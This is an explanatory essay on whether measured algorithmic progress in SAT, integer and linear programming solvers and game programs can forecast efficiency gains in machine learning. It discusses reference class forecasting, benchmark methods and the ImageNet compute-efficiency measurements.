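# Does progress on classical algorithms predict efficiency gains in machine learning?

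## The claim and what it would take to test it

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the computation a program needs to reach the same result on the same hardware. Computer scientists have recorded it for decades in well-defined problems such as integer programming (finding the best whole-number answer under linear constraints), Boolean satisfiability (determining whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true), and chess. When an old program and a new one run on the same machine, the new one generally finds the same answer in far less time or, in chess, plays far better in the same time.

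Machine learning, in which a program learns its abilities from examples, has its own version of this quantity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to progress at the frontier: compute (hardware, software and infrastructure), algorithms, and data. It estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5x a year and, relying on a 2024 study, that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly 2–6x a year. The measurements behind figures like these begin around 2012, so forecasters have turned to older programs with longer records.

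Solvers for old problems have improved at measurable rates, and the question is whether to expect the same of machine learning. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) surveyed solvers and game programs partly to answer a question like this. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured an efficiency gain in machine learning itself and suggested that it might extend an older trend, something like a Moore's law for optimization problems. Moore's law is the observation that the transistor density of computer chips doubles about every two years.

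### Borrowing from a reference class

Forecasters call this method reference class forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases that they treat as similar enough to a new case to predict it. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, applies the method to the costs of public works in three steps: find a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The forecaster does not try to foresee the particular events that will help or hinder the project. Flyvbjerg, following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, calls this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which is a forecast built from the details of the case.

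Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

For machine learning, the inside view would be a list of ideas that researchers have yet to try, with a guess at how much each would help. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores the list and looks up how fast other algorithms improved. But the curriculum story makes the outside view look easier to apply than it is, because nobody on the team doubted which other teams were comparable. Flyvbjerg warns that choosing a class is harder where precedents are scarce, such as when new and unfamiliar technologies are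 introduced.

In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method in 2025 and found a generally favorable record, with the recurring proviso that past projects must closely resemble the new one. In one study they discuss, Batselier and Vanhoucke forecast a single construction project from four classes, ranging from construction projects in general to office finishing works, and the method beat its rivals only when the class was similar enough. Narrowing a broad, varied class gives closer matches but leaves too few of them for statistics. For fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built, the review cites a proposal to use other kinds of project with similar novelty and complexity. Someone who predicts neural networks from integer programming has much the same problem, because there are very few cases to work from. Grace covered six domains,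 and one of them was machine learning.

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different track records, so the probability assigned to an outcome depends on the class chosen. Critics usually raise this problem against frequentism, which defines probability as frequency within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations face versions of it too.

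Training a neural network is a computation, like running a solver. It is also a statistical estimate and a young, well-funded industrial technology. A forecaster cannot tell from the records of these reference classes which one to use. A more recent paper, *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The future efficiency of machine learning is an individual case, so choosing solvers as its reference class requires an argument about how the two kinds of progress work.

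### Rate, ratio and shape

A forecaster can most directly borrow a rate of improvement from old solvers, such as one doubling of efficiency every so many months. Grace applied this approach to an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement of AI by AI. She reasoned that if algorithms robustly become twice as good in half a year to five years, the explosion might take that long too. But she cautioned that the raw rates might not carry over, because such an AI would probably have more productive researchers and more investment behind it than any earlier algorithm.

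A more modest claim is that the ratio of algorithmic progress to hardware progress carries over to machine learning, whatever the pace of either. Grace put the gains from algorithms at fifty to one hundred percent of those from hardware over the same years. That ratio would carry over if something ties the two kinds of progress together, but otherwise a similar ratio in machine learning would be a coincidence.

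Progress can also be smooth or come in jumps. A 16x gain over eight years could come as about 1.4x every year or as one leap in the fifth year. The average rate is the same, but for a forecast only two years ahead, the difference matters more than the average. Grace found mostly incremental improvement, which looked fairly smooth on the scale of years. Some of the smoothness in such records comes from averaging, as Hernandez and Brown point out for one solver benchmark that pooled many problems of varying difficulty. For language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes less even progress, with long stretches of refinement between rare changes in the basic design of the network.

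### Measuring progress in machine learning

A machine learning model is a program with many adjustable values. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the errors. The loss is a number that measures how large the errors are. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers.

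Computer scientists usually rate an algorithm by how the number of operations it needs grows with the size of the problem. To sort a list of length n perfectly, quicksort needs a number of operations proportional to n log n on average, while many other methods need a number proportional to n². Hernandez and Brown explain that this approach does not work for machine learning, because a trained network gives only approximate answers and nobody has a clear measure of how difficult its problem is. They therefore set a performance threshold, a score or loss that every compared model must reach, and count the training compute each model needs to reach it.

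One can also hold compute fixed and measure how much capability rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. Only the version with a fixed capability threshold can be compared with a solver's running time, because both track the fall in compute or time needed to reach the same result.

A scaling law shows how the two versions fit together. It is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to its compute, size or data. For compute it often has the form

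L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each training method has its own curve. A better method reaches the threshold at lower compute, so its curve lies further to the left. Gundlach and colleagues express the distance as a function f(C): where the old method needs compute C, the new one reaches the same performance with C/f(C). The value of f is the compute-equivalent gain, the number of times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. With a gain of 10, a training run of 10^20 FLOP shrinks to 10^19.

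### Three conditions

Solver timings are easy to interpret because solvers have certain features, and there is reason to suspect that machine learning lacks three of them.

Measuring progress over time requires a task that stays the same. People who time solvers use fixed instances, which are exactly specified problems, such as a given equation system, that programs from any year can attempt. Machine learning researchers tend to move to a new test once models have mastered the old one. By Hernandez and Brown's count, models took 15 years to reach human level on the handwritten digits of MNIST, seven years on the photographs of ImageNet, and nine months on the language test GLUE. This makes it hard to assemble a record that spans decades at a single performance threshold, and a forecaster who joins short records end to end has to assume that a gain on the old task carries over to the new one.

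**Data cannot replace computation in a timed contest between solvers.** Both programs receive the same file, which contains the whole problem. In machine learning, developers choose what a model learns from, and cleaner or better-targeted examples can bring it to the threshold with less compute while the algorithm stays the same. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), prefers the term "software progress" for this reason. He suspects that better data accounts for most of what researchers have been calling algorithmic progress, though he is not sure the numbers support this. Records of solver performance can't be used to predict savings from better data, because the solvers all worked on identical files.

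**The gain does not depend on scale.** In the notation above, this would mean that f(C) is the same at every C. If a new method's gain instead triples with each tenfold increase in compute, developers who increase their compute budgets 5x a year will see the gain grow about 2.2x a year. A chart of efficiency against time will then show steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody has invented anything since the method appeared. The result will also depend on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues work through a series of increasingly large language models that share one design. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, an older type of network, but stays at 2x when measured against a standard Transformer, the type that displaced the LSTM.

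Older algorithms can fail the scale condition too. Based on growth formulas alone, with base-2 logarithms, quicksort's advantage over an n² method is about 100x for a list of a thousand items and about 50,000x for a list of a million. The comparison therefore depends on whether the people who measured each kind of progress held the scale fixed or let it grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of such algorithms as only weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from past progress.

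### Counting in doublings

Studies report gains over periods of different lengths, so a comparison needs a common unit. The number of doublings in a gain is its logarithm to base 2, and dividing by the doublings of hardware over the same years gives the ratio of doublings:

doublings = log2(total gain)

ratio of doublings = algorithmic doublings / hardware doublings

The baseline for hardware is one doubling every two years, or four doublings in eight years. If a hypothetical program becomes 16x more efficient in eight years, its efficiency also doubles four times, so the ratio of its doublings to hardware's is 1. If it gained only 4x, its efficiency would double twice, for a ratio of 0.5. Dividing the raw factors would be misleading because the result depends on the length of the period. With the same two trends, the program's gain would be a quarter of hardware's after eight years (4x against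 16x) but a sixteenth after sixteen years (16x against 256x), while the ratio of doublings would be 0.5 in both cases.

On this scale, Grace's range of fifty to one hundred percent corresponds to a ratio between 0.5 and 1, if her gains are counted in doublings. Recent claims about language models are much higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8, 6 or 7½ months, giving ratios of 3, 4 and 3.2. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only about 1.6x a year with both data and model size fixed, a ratio of about 1.4. Because he fixed size as well, his figure does not isolate the effect of data, but it does show how much the ratio can depend on what the measurer allows to vary.

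The two-year doubling is a convention. Hernandez and Brown use it when they attribute an 11x gain over seven years to Moore's law, and Gundlach and colleagues use it for their figure of 32x over ten. Actual hardware trends differ from it and vary with the period and with whether one measures chip density, speed or operations per dollar. Grace, for instance, gives a ten-thousand-fold rise in computing power over two decades, which is about 13 doublings rather than 10. An algorithm that doubled its efficiency ten times in those decades would have a ratio of 1 by the convention and 0.75 by her figure. An error in the baseline changes all ratios from the same years by the same factor, so their order stays the same. But it can distort comparisons between decades, and it makes a ratio slightly above or below 1 poor evidence that algorithms outpaced hardware or fell behind it.

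## Old and new solvers timed on the same problems

The classical programs with the best timing data solve satisfiability (SAT) and integer programming problems. A SAT solver either finds an assignment of true and false values that meets a set of conditions or proves that none exists. For example, a small instance might require that x or y is true, that x is false or z is true, and that y and z are not both true. Making x and z true and y false meets all three conditions, so the instance is satisfiable. Three variables allow only eight assignments, but 300 allow about 10^90, so a solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. Most modern solvers do this by clause learning. When some choices lead to a contradiction, the solver traces which of them caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination.

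Mixed integer programming (MIP) is integer programming in which some of the variables may be fractions. For example, maximize x + y where 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and x and y are whole numbers, positive or negative. Two whole numbers cannot add up to one half, so the best possible value is 0. The standard method, branch and bound, first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program (LP) that is much easier to solve. The LP has the answer ½, for example with x = ½ and y = 0. Since x has to be whole, the solver splits the problem into a case with x ≤ 0 and a case with x ≥ 1 and solves each as an LP. In the second case it gets ½ again, now with x = 1 and y = −½, so it has to split on y, and it can keep splitting forever.

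Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, uses a slightly longer form of this example to explain why branch and bound made no progress in 1.4 days on a customer's model with only 51 variables. If the solver first checks whether the total must be a whole number, it can round ½ down to 0 and stop. This check gives an instant answer to a problem that even a faster computer would have searched endlessly without it. Such gains are hard to express as a speedup, which complicates almost every measurement below.

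### What Grace timed and what she estimated

Grace had real timings for SAT. The organizers of the SAT competition run all entrants on common machines and publish the results, and she used the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011, with 190,074 timings on 3,015 instances. For each instance reused in a later contest, she divided the best time in the later contest by the best time in the earlier one. Only 189 industrial and handcrafted instances allowed this comparison. She averaged the ratios instead of adding up the seconds because the instances spanned about six orders of magnitude in difficulty, and the slowest few would have dominated the total. On average, an instance took 35 percent less time after two years, or 19 percent less per year. The competition also includes random instances, and the organizers generate new ones for each contest from the same distributions. For these, the annual reduction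 was 12 percent at the 25th percentile of solving times and 29 percent at the 75th.

Grace's summary nevertheless puts SAT progress at 5–15 percent a year, and she does not explain why this is lower than the rates in most of her tables. If hardware performance doubles every two years, 5–15 percent a year equals about 0.1 to 0.4 algorithmic doublings per hardware doubling, while the tables give about 0.4 to 1. As she points out, her averaging method also understates progress somewhat, because it gives extra weight to instances that solvers happened to finish unusually quickly in the first year. However, the 2011 contest ran on newer processors with 32 GB of memory instead of 2 GB, so hardware may account for some of the large gain in that last interval.

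Grace's chess figure is based on Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning a little under two games in three. The best programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades, but they ran on ever faster machines, so Grace looked for estimates of how many points the faster hardware added and credited the rest to software. Those estimates vary widely. Levy and Newborn, who wrote about computer chess, say that a sixfold speedup lets a program search one move deeper and that each extra level adds about 200 points at moderate strength, or 77 points per doubling of speed. The figure given on chess forums is 60. Grace also examined a Swedish ratings list that changed its machines in 2008. She tried to separate the effects of processor speed, extra cores and a new operating system, and attributed 0 to 30 points to a doubling of speed.

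With one doubling every two years, hardware could therefore account for between zero and almost 40 of the 50 points. Grace says that the data are very noisy but consistent with hardware supplying about half. If hardware supplies half, the ratio of doublings is 1. The ratio would be 0.7 at 60 points per doubling and 2.3 at 30 points. Grace found one direct comparison, a ratings list that holds hardware constant. On that list, a leading program of 2013 stood 256 points above the best program of 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone.

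The figure for Go comes from the same kind of subtraction, but the data are poorer. Go players offset a difference in strength by giving the weaker side extra stones at the start, and programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. Many of the ratings come from an online server where programs could run on any hardware. For earlier years, Grace relied partly on the beliefs of people in the computer Go community. One of them, the programmer David Fotland, warned that the early data were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments. In experiments with two sets of Go programs, each doubling of computation improved play, but by less each time. From these experiments, Grace judged that hardware again accounted for around half of the improvement.

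She does not separate the effects of hardware and algorithms for factoring large numbers. The record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. Teams also used about ten thousand times more processor time on the later records than on those of 1990. She summarizes this as a rise in computing power, but the figure is measured in years of work by a processor of fixed speed, so it grows when teams use more machines or run them longer, as well as when chips get faster.

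Grace's evidence on physics simulation is a chart from a 2004 report that argued for more support for such simulations. The chart shows software and hardware contributing about equally to simulations of magnetic fusion. According to the same report, between 1970 and 1995 algorithms sped up one kind of magnetism simulation by seven orders of magnitude and computers by three, a ratio of 2.3. Grace assumes its authors picked examples that showed progress. In MIP, she found that some solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year, a ratio of 2, but most of the evidence for this came from one benchmark.

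### Bixby's benchmark

*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a test of successive versions of the solver CPLEX. In late 2007, Bixby, who had spent years developing commercial solvers, compiled the twelve versions released since 1991 for a bank of identical machines. He ran each on a library of real problems that he had gathered from companies and academics over almost twenty years, with a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, per problem. For every pair of consecutive versions, he took the problems that at least one had solved, divided the older version's time by the newer version's, and calculated the geometric mean of the ratios. If one version had failed, he counted its time as 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the means gave a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold.

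He then extended the series with Gurobi, a newer solver. Its first version performed about as well as the last CPLEX in the series on public benchmarks in 2009, and by 2012 its developers had measured a further gain of 16.2x. Multiplying this by the CPLEX gain gives about 470,000x, the source of the common claim that MIP solvers became half a million times faster in about twenty years. That is 18.8 doublings in 21 years, or one every 13 months. Assuming hardware speed doubles every two years, it doubled 10.5 times over the same period, a gain of about 1,500x. Solvers therefore doubled in speed 1.8 times as often as hardware.

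Sources differ on the details, but most of the differences matter little. Bixby's article gives the number of problems as 1,892, and Hernandez and Brown repeat it, while Grace and Bixby's 2015 slides give 1,852. The slides also show that Bixby started with a library of 2,791 problems and removed 559 easy ones, 348 duplicates and 22 whose LPs were too hard, which leaves 1,862. The speedups differ too. The slides give Gurobi's gain up to 2012 as 12.8x rather than 16.2x, and the total gain from 1991 to 2015 as over 1.1 million. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on such solvers, gives 780,000 for the same years. These two totals still give similar ratios, 1.7 and 1.6.

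The time limit matters more because it can hide most of a large speedup. Suppose the old solver would need a year for a problem that the new one solves in 300 seconds. The true speedup is about 105,000x, but the test stops the old solver after 30,000 seconds, so the recorded speedup is 100x. Older versions hit the limit more often, so Hernandez and Brown call the benchmark's overall estimate conservative.

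Multiplying the steps together has the opposite effect and raises the estimated total speedup. If the set of problems stays the same, the product of the geometric means for each step exactly equals the geometric mean for the first version against the last. Bixby's set changed from step to step because he left out problems that neither version had solved. Suppose one problem takes 100 seconds on the first version, 10 on the second and 1 on the third, while another times out at 30,000 seconds on the first two versions and takes 300 seconds on the third. Bixby's method uses only the first problem for the first step, a gain of 10x. For the second step it averages gains of 10x and 100x into about 32x, which makes the total about 316x. Comparing the first and third versions directly gives 100x on both problems. Leaving the hard problem out of the first step assumes that it also became ten times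 faster in that step, which may be true but can't be confirmed from runs that timed out.

The two methods give very different answers on the actual benchmark. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier measurements, including Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX. Lodi reported a mean speedup of only 67.9x on 1,734 problems, with the same time limit as Bixby. The old version solved 15.0 percent of 1,852 problems and the new one 67.1 percent. This looks like Bixby's test summarized another way. Over those sixteen years, Lodi's 67.9x is a ratio of about 0.8, while Bixby's 29,000x is a ratio of almost 1.9. Lodi's number is best read as a lower bound, because the time limit hides most of the gain on problems the old version failed to solve. Bixby's number depends on an assumption about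 those same problems. The half-million figure is based on Bixby's summary, the more generous of the two.

Bixby also headed Gurobi and, as Hernandez and Brown note, had an incentive to show a lot of progress. He designed the benchmark and chose the averaging method, and his company measured the later gains. Hernandez and Brown add that they know of no related field with as much measured algorithmic progress over the period.

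### Solvers of 2001 and 2020 on one machine

Koch and colleagues, some of whom work for a solver company, repeated the comparison for a later period with several vendors' solvers. For each problem, they compared the fastest of three solvers from around 2001 with the fastest of five from around 2020, running all of them on the same 2018-era processor. On the problems that both groups could solve, algorithms had become about 50 times faster for MIP and about nine times faster for LP. To measure the hardware gain separately, they ran the same code on a Pentium III and on the modern processor, which was about 20 times faster.

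These averages hide enormous differences between problems. With hardware included, one of their sample problems sped up 33x and another 43,725x. They excluded 149 problems from a standard library that no old solver could finish in 24 hours, though new solvers finish many of them quickly, so they believe the averages considerably underestimate algorithmic progress. They also admit that there was no neutral way to include those problems, because a researcher could get any speedup factor by adding more of them and raising the time limit.

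They describe a typical life cycle for a MIP problem. At first no program can solve it, and the first solution almost always comes from a better algorithm. Better algorithms and faster hardware then both reduce the solving time, until the problem counts as easy. After that, nearly all gains come from hardware. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on how many problems in the test are at each stage. Five problems from a 2003 library were still at the first stage at the time of the study, despite considerable effort to solve them.

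On the two-year convention, the 19-year speedups of 50x for MIP and 9x for LP give ratios of about 0.6 and 0.3. But the convention implies a hardware gain of more than 700x, and Koch and colleagues found that processors were only 20 times faster on this kind of work. Chip makers had used many of the additional transistors for extra cores, which old solvers cannot use for MIP. Against the measured 20x, the ratios become 1.3 for MIP and 0.7 for LP. So whether MIP algorithms outpaced hardware in these two decades depends on which kind of hardware progress one counts.

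### The time leap

In his 2015 slides, Bixby said that modern software on a 1991 machine would solve a MIP about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a modern machine. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran this kind of contest for SAT in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. Their software team was three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 Pentium III, and their hardware team was three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 server. Both had 900 seconds for each of 200 instances.

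The new solvers on the old machine solved 77, 98 and 106 instances, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 71, 76 and 93. Each team solved 124 instances in total, counting every instance that at least one member solved. When Fichte and colleagues ran new solvers on the new machine, each solved between 188 and 195. They conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, with a slight advantage for the software team. Since the teams solved about equally many instances, the ratio of algorithmic doublings to hardware doublings must be roughly 1 for the machines they used. If those machines differed in speed by 20 to 40 times, as Koch's measurements and the lower clock speed of this Pentium suggest, SAT algorithms gained four or five doublings in two decades. Under the convention that hardware doubles every two years, the ratio would be about 0.4 to 0.5, which is above the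 figure in Grace's summary and near the bottom of the range in her tables.

A solver's speed depends on how well it suits the machine, so a clean division of progress into a hardware share and a software share is partly artificial. MapleSat won a 2019 SAT contest, but on the old machine it solved fewer instances than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Grasp, the oldest solver, gained almost nothing from twenty years of hardware progress (73 instances on the old machine and 76 on the new), while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. The team also rejected recent contest problems because some were too large to run on the old machine, and new solvers may have improved the most on those.

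More recent work makes it even harder to separate progress in algorithms from progress in hardware. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speedup of MIP solvers since the early 2000s, including hardware, at three to six orders of magnitude. The 1,000x total of Koch and colleagues would be at the bottom of that range. In 2020 none of the leading solvers they knew of used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which researchers train neural networks. Since then researchers have developed LP methods that suit GPUs. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) compares five of them with Gurobi on 18 LPs derived from a standard MIP library. The best of the five solved 17 within five hours, and Gurobi solved 14. On one problem that method took 3 seconds and Gurobi took 31 minutes,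 but on another it took more than three and a half hours and Gurobi took seven minutes. LP solvers may be entering another period of rapid improvement, but the gain would not come from algorithms alone, because the new methods depend on a different type of chip.

### How fixed the problems were

Old and new solvers can be timed on the same problems, but the collections of problems change over time. Of the 1,294 industrial and handcrafted problems in Grace's SAT data, organizers used only 279 in more than one contest and 14 in all three. Grace worries that they may have kept the problems they expected to remain suitably difficult. Koch and colleagues see a similar bias in MIP libraries, because people rarely contribute a problem that a solver solves on the first attempt. Problems that were far too hard for the solvers of their time are also scarce, because companies avoid building models that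 current solvers cannot handle.

Developers can also tune their programs to known problems. Competition between MIP vendors became fierce in the 2010s, and Koch and colleagues say that considerable tuning on two public problem libraries clearly helped the newer solvers and may inflate the measured progress. Grace checked for this in SAT using random instances, which developers cannot have seen. She argues that progress was faster on these than on the other instances, so tuning had little effect. Her tables only partly support this. Progress on random instances was faster by the 75th percentile measure, at 29 percent a year against 19 for the others, but slower by the 25th percentile measure, at 12 percent.

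Despite these weaknesses, the comparison is exact for any single problem, because the input and the required answer stay the same. Bixby's slides include a production-planning LP with 401,640 constraints, which he ran on a single 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version 59 seconds, a total speedup of about 43,500x. All three used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, but the later versions implemented it better. The average LP gained far less than this one.

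### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

Progress looks smooth mainly in averages over many problems or in totals that include hardware. This applies to the progress that Grace reported and to the 13-month doubling that Hernandez and Brown found surprisingly consistent in Bixby's data. Individual SAT problems often went in one step from timing out to being solved easily. In records that Grace cites, one problem took a leading 1994 solver 311 seconds and a leading 1996 solver 0.02 seconds. Even her averages were uneven, since the annual reduction for industrial and handcrafted problems was 13 percent in the first two-year interval and 36 percent in the second.

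Progress in computer chess also looks smooth largely because computers got faster every year. On the ratings list with constant hardware, almost all of the progress between 2006 and 2013 came from one jump in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka appeared.

In Bixby's benchmark, CPLEX became more than 10 times faster between two consecutive versions in 1998. Theorists had published useful ideas about integer programming for thirty years, but vendors had put almost none of them into commercial solvers. That year the CPLEX developers set out to include as many as they could. The new version came from a decision to use old research, so no one could have predicted its date from a chart of publications.

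The apparent steadiness also depends on where the record begins and ends. Bixby says that the basic MIP methods in commercial solvers hardly changed between the 1970s and the late 1990s, and that the solvers got faster only because computers and LP methods did. In the mid-1980s, experts thought LP algorithms were mature. Between 1988 and 2004, however, better algorithms made LP solving about 3,300 times faster, compared with 1,600 times from better machines. The standard LP methods then made essentially no progress from 2004 until Bixby's article in 2012. Extending the current trend would therefore have predicted too little progress in 1985 and too much in 2004.

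### No single rate

The table lists the timed records. Its fourth column uses the two-year hardware doubling, and the last uses the hardware gain that the researchers reported or, for the time leap, the machines they used.

| Record | Years | Gain from algorithms | Ratio of doublings, two-year convention | Ratio, reported hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT contests, summary of Grace | 2007–2011 | 5–15% a year | 0.1–0.4 | – |
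| SAT contests, tables of Grace | 2007–2011 | 12–29% less time a year | 0.4–1.0 | – |
| SAT time leap, Fichte and colleagues | about 1999–2019 | roughly equal to hardware | about 0.4–0.5 | about 1 |
| MIP, multiplied steps, Bixby | 1991–2012 | 470,000x | 1.8 | – |
| MIP, direct comparison by Lodi | 1991–2007 | 67.9x | 0.8 | – |
| MIP, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50x | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| LP, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 3,300x | 1.5 | 1.1 |
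| LP, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9x | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Grace's overall estimate is that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. Her SAT figure of 5 to 15 percent a year falls below that range, and her MIP figure of one doubling a year falls above it. The range best fits chess, Go and fusion simulation, but she estimated the hardware share in the two games instead of measuring it, and the fusion chart came from people arguing for more support. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a reference page for forecasters, repeats her range "with low confidence". Grace advises treating many such estimates as optimistic, since people tend to report on problems that have improved quickly.

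The ratios in the fourth column run from 0.1 to 1.8. If hardware gains 16x over eight years, as the convention assumes, a ratio of 0.1 would mean that algorithms gained about 1.3x in that time, and a ratio of 1.8 that they gained about 150x. Some of this spread comes from how the gains were measured, as the two MIP figures for CPLEX show. But LP and MIP also differ in the study by Koch and colleagues, which used the same machine and nearly the same method for both, so better measurement would narrow the range without reducing it to one number. For a forecast of machine learning, these records support the modest claim that algorithms can improve about as fast as hardware for a decade or two, but no particular rate.

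### Machine learning as the sixth domain

Grace could not put her sixth domain, machine learning, on this scale because researchers reported progress as accuracy. For example, the accuracy of programs that parse sentences rose from 60–77 percent in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992 and 93.2 percent in 2008, on tests that are not fully comparable. The shrinking gains in percentage points make it look as though the field was running out of ideas, and Grace describes progress in many areas of machine learning as steeply diminishing. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told a colleague of hers that in language and vision, early successes were followed by years of hard work for small gains.

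The choice of unit is partly responsible. Grace points out that one more percentage point of accuracy probably makes translation software more useful at 90 percent than at 30 percent. She also cites an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify what a photograph showed. Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15 percent when everyone else had about 25 percent. LeCun attributed the success to a well-established kind of neural network, a large dataset, and a very efficient GPU program that could train the network in about a week.

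The drop from 25 to 15 percent does not show how much computation the new method saved, because the older methods might have reached 15 percent with ten times the computation, with a million times, or not at all. To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, Grace would have needed to know how much training compute the old and new methods used to reach the same accuracy, and she did not have those figures in 2013.

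## The 2020 measurements: retraining neural networks to a past score

Seven years after Grace's survey, Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI supplied the missing figures by training old and new networks themselves. They acknowledged taking the idea of holding performance constant from classical computer science. They chose image recognition because its record went back to AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's score.

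### Sixteen networks, one threshold

Every network in the study learned from the same 1.28 million labeled photographs and was then tested on photographs it had not seen. Top-5 accuracy is the share of those new photographs whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet to 79.1 percent and used that score as the performance threshold. The original AlexNet paper reports 83 percent. The scores may differ because Hernandez and Brown used a single central crop of each photograph, while some of the original papers did not.

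For each network they then calculated

training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

where an epoch is one pass through all the training photographs, and the number of epochs is however many the network needed to match AlexNet. AlexNet itself uses 0.77 billion operations per image and trained for 90 epochs, which makes about 8.9 × 10^16 FLOP. OpenAI's published total is three times that, presumably because working out how to adjust the network after each guess takes about twice as many operations as the guess. The factor of three applies to every network, so it does not affect the comparison.

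The study needed little new code because Hernandez and Brown used the example versions of well-known networks that come with PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, along with a few other public re-implementations. They trained 15 networks and mostly kept the recommended settings. The creators of EfficientNet-b0, the network that needed the least compute, sent them figures from their own training runs.

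Some newer networks needed more compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1 percent accuracy. VGG-11 needed 38 percent more, though its final accuracy was far higher. ResNet-50, from 2015, needed 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet but almost twice as much as GoogLeNet, from 2014. Researchers designed most of these networks to be as accurate as possible, not to reach 79.1 percent with little compute. The 44x figure tracks the most efficient network at each date, so it does not describe the typical network.

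### Fewer passes and cheaper passes

Hernandez and Brown split each gain into a factor for fewer epochs and a factor for fewer operations per epoch. The table shows the networks that held the efficiency record at some point. The dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of records that the company opened alongside the study. A factor below 1 means the newer network needed more epochs, or more operations per epoch, than AlexNet.

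| Network | Date | Epochs needed | Billion FLOP per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
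| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet requires more computation per image than AlexNet, but it needed only 8 epochs to reach the target score. The ShuffleNets needed more epochs than GoogLeNet, but they made up for it by using very little computation in each one. EfficientNet-b0 cut the number of epochs from 20 to 4, while the computation per image nearly tripled. AlexNet processed about 115 million images over its 90 epochs, counting repeats, and EfficientNet-b0 processed about 5 million.

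Hernandez and Brown report that most researchers found the gains surprisingly large and regular. The gains in the table are less regular than the average of one doubling every 16 months suggests. After GoogLeNet, no network in the study set a new record for 31 months. Then MobileNet and the first ShuffleNet, less than three months apart, raised the gain from 4.3x to 21x. Solver records also had long pauses and sudden jumps.

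"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" attributes most of the 44-fold reduction in training compute to five ideas. Batch normalization rescales the numbers passing through a network during training. Residual connections add a layer's input back to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Sparsity leaves out many of the connections between neighboring layers. The other two are choosing a suitable network size and architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs.

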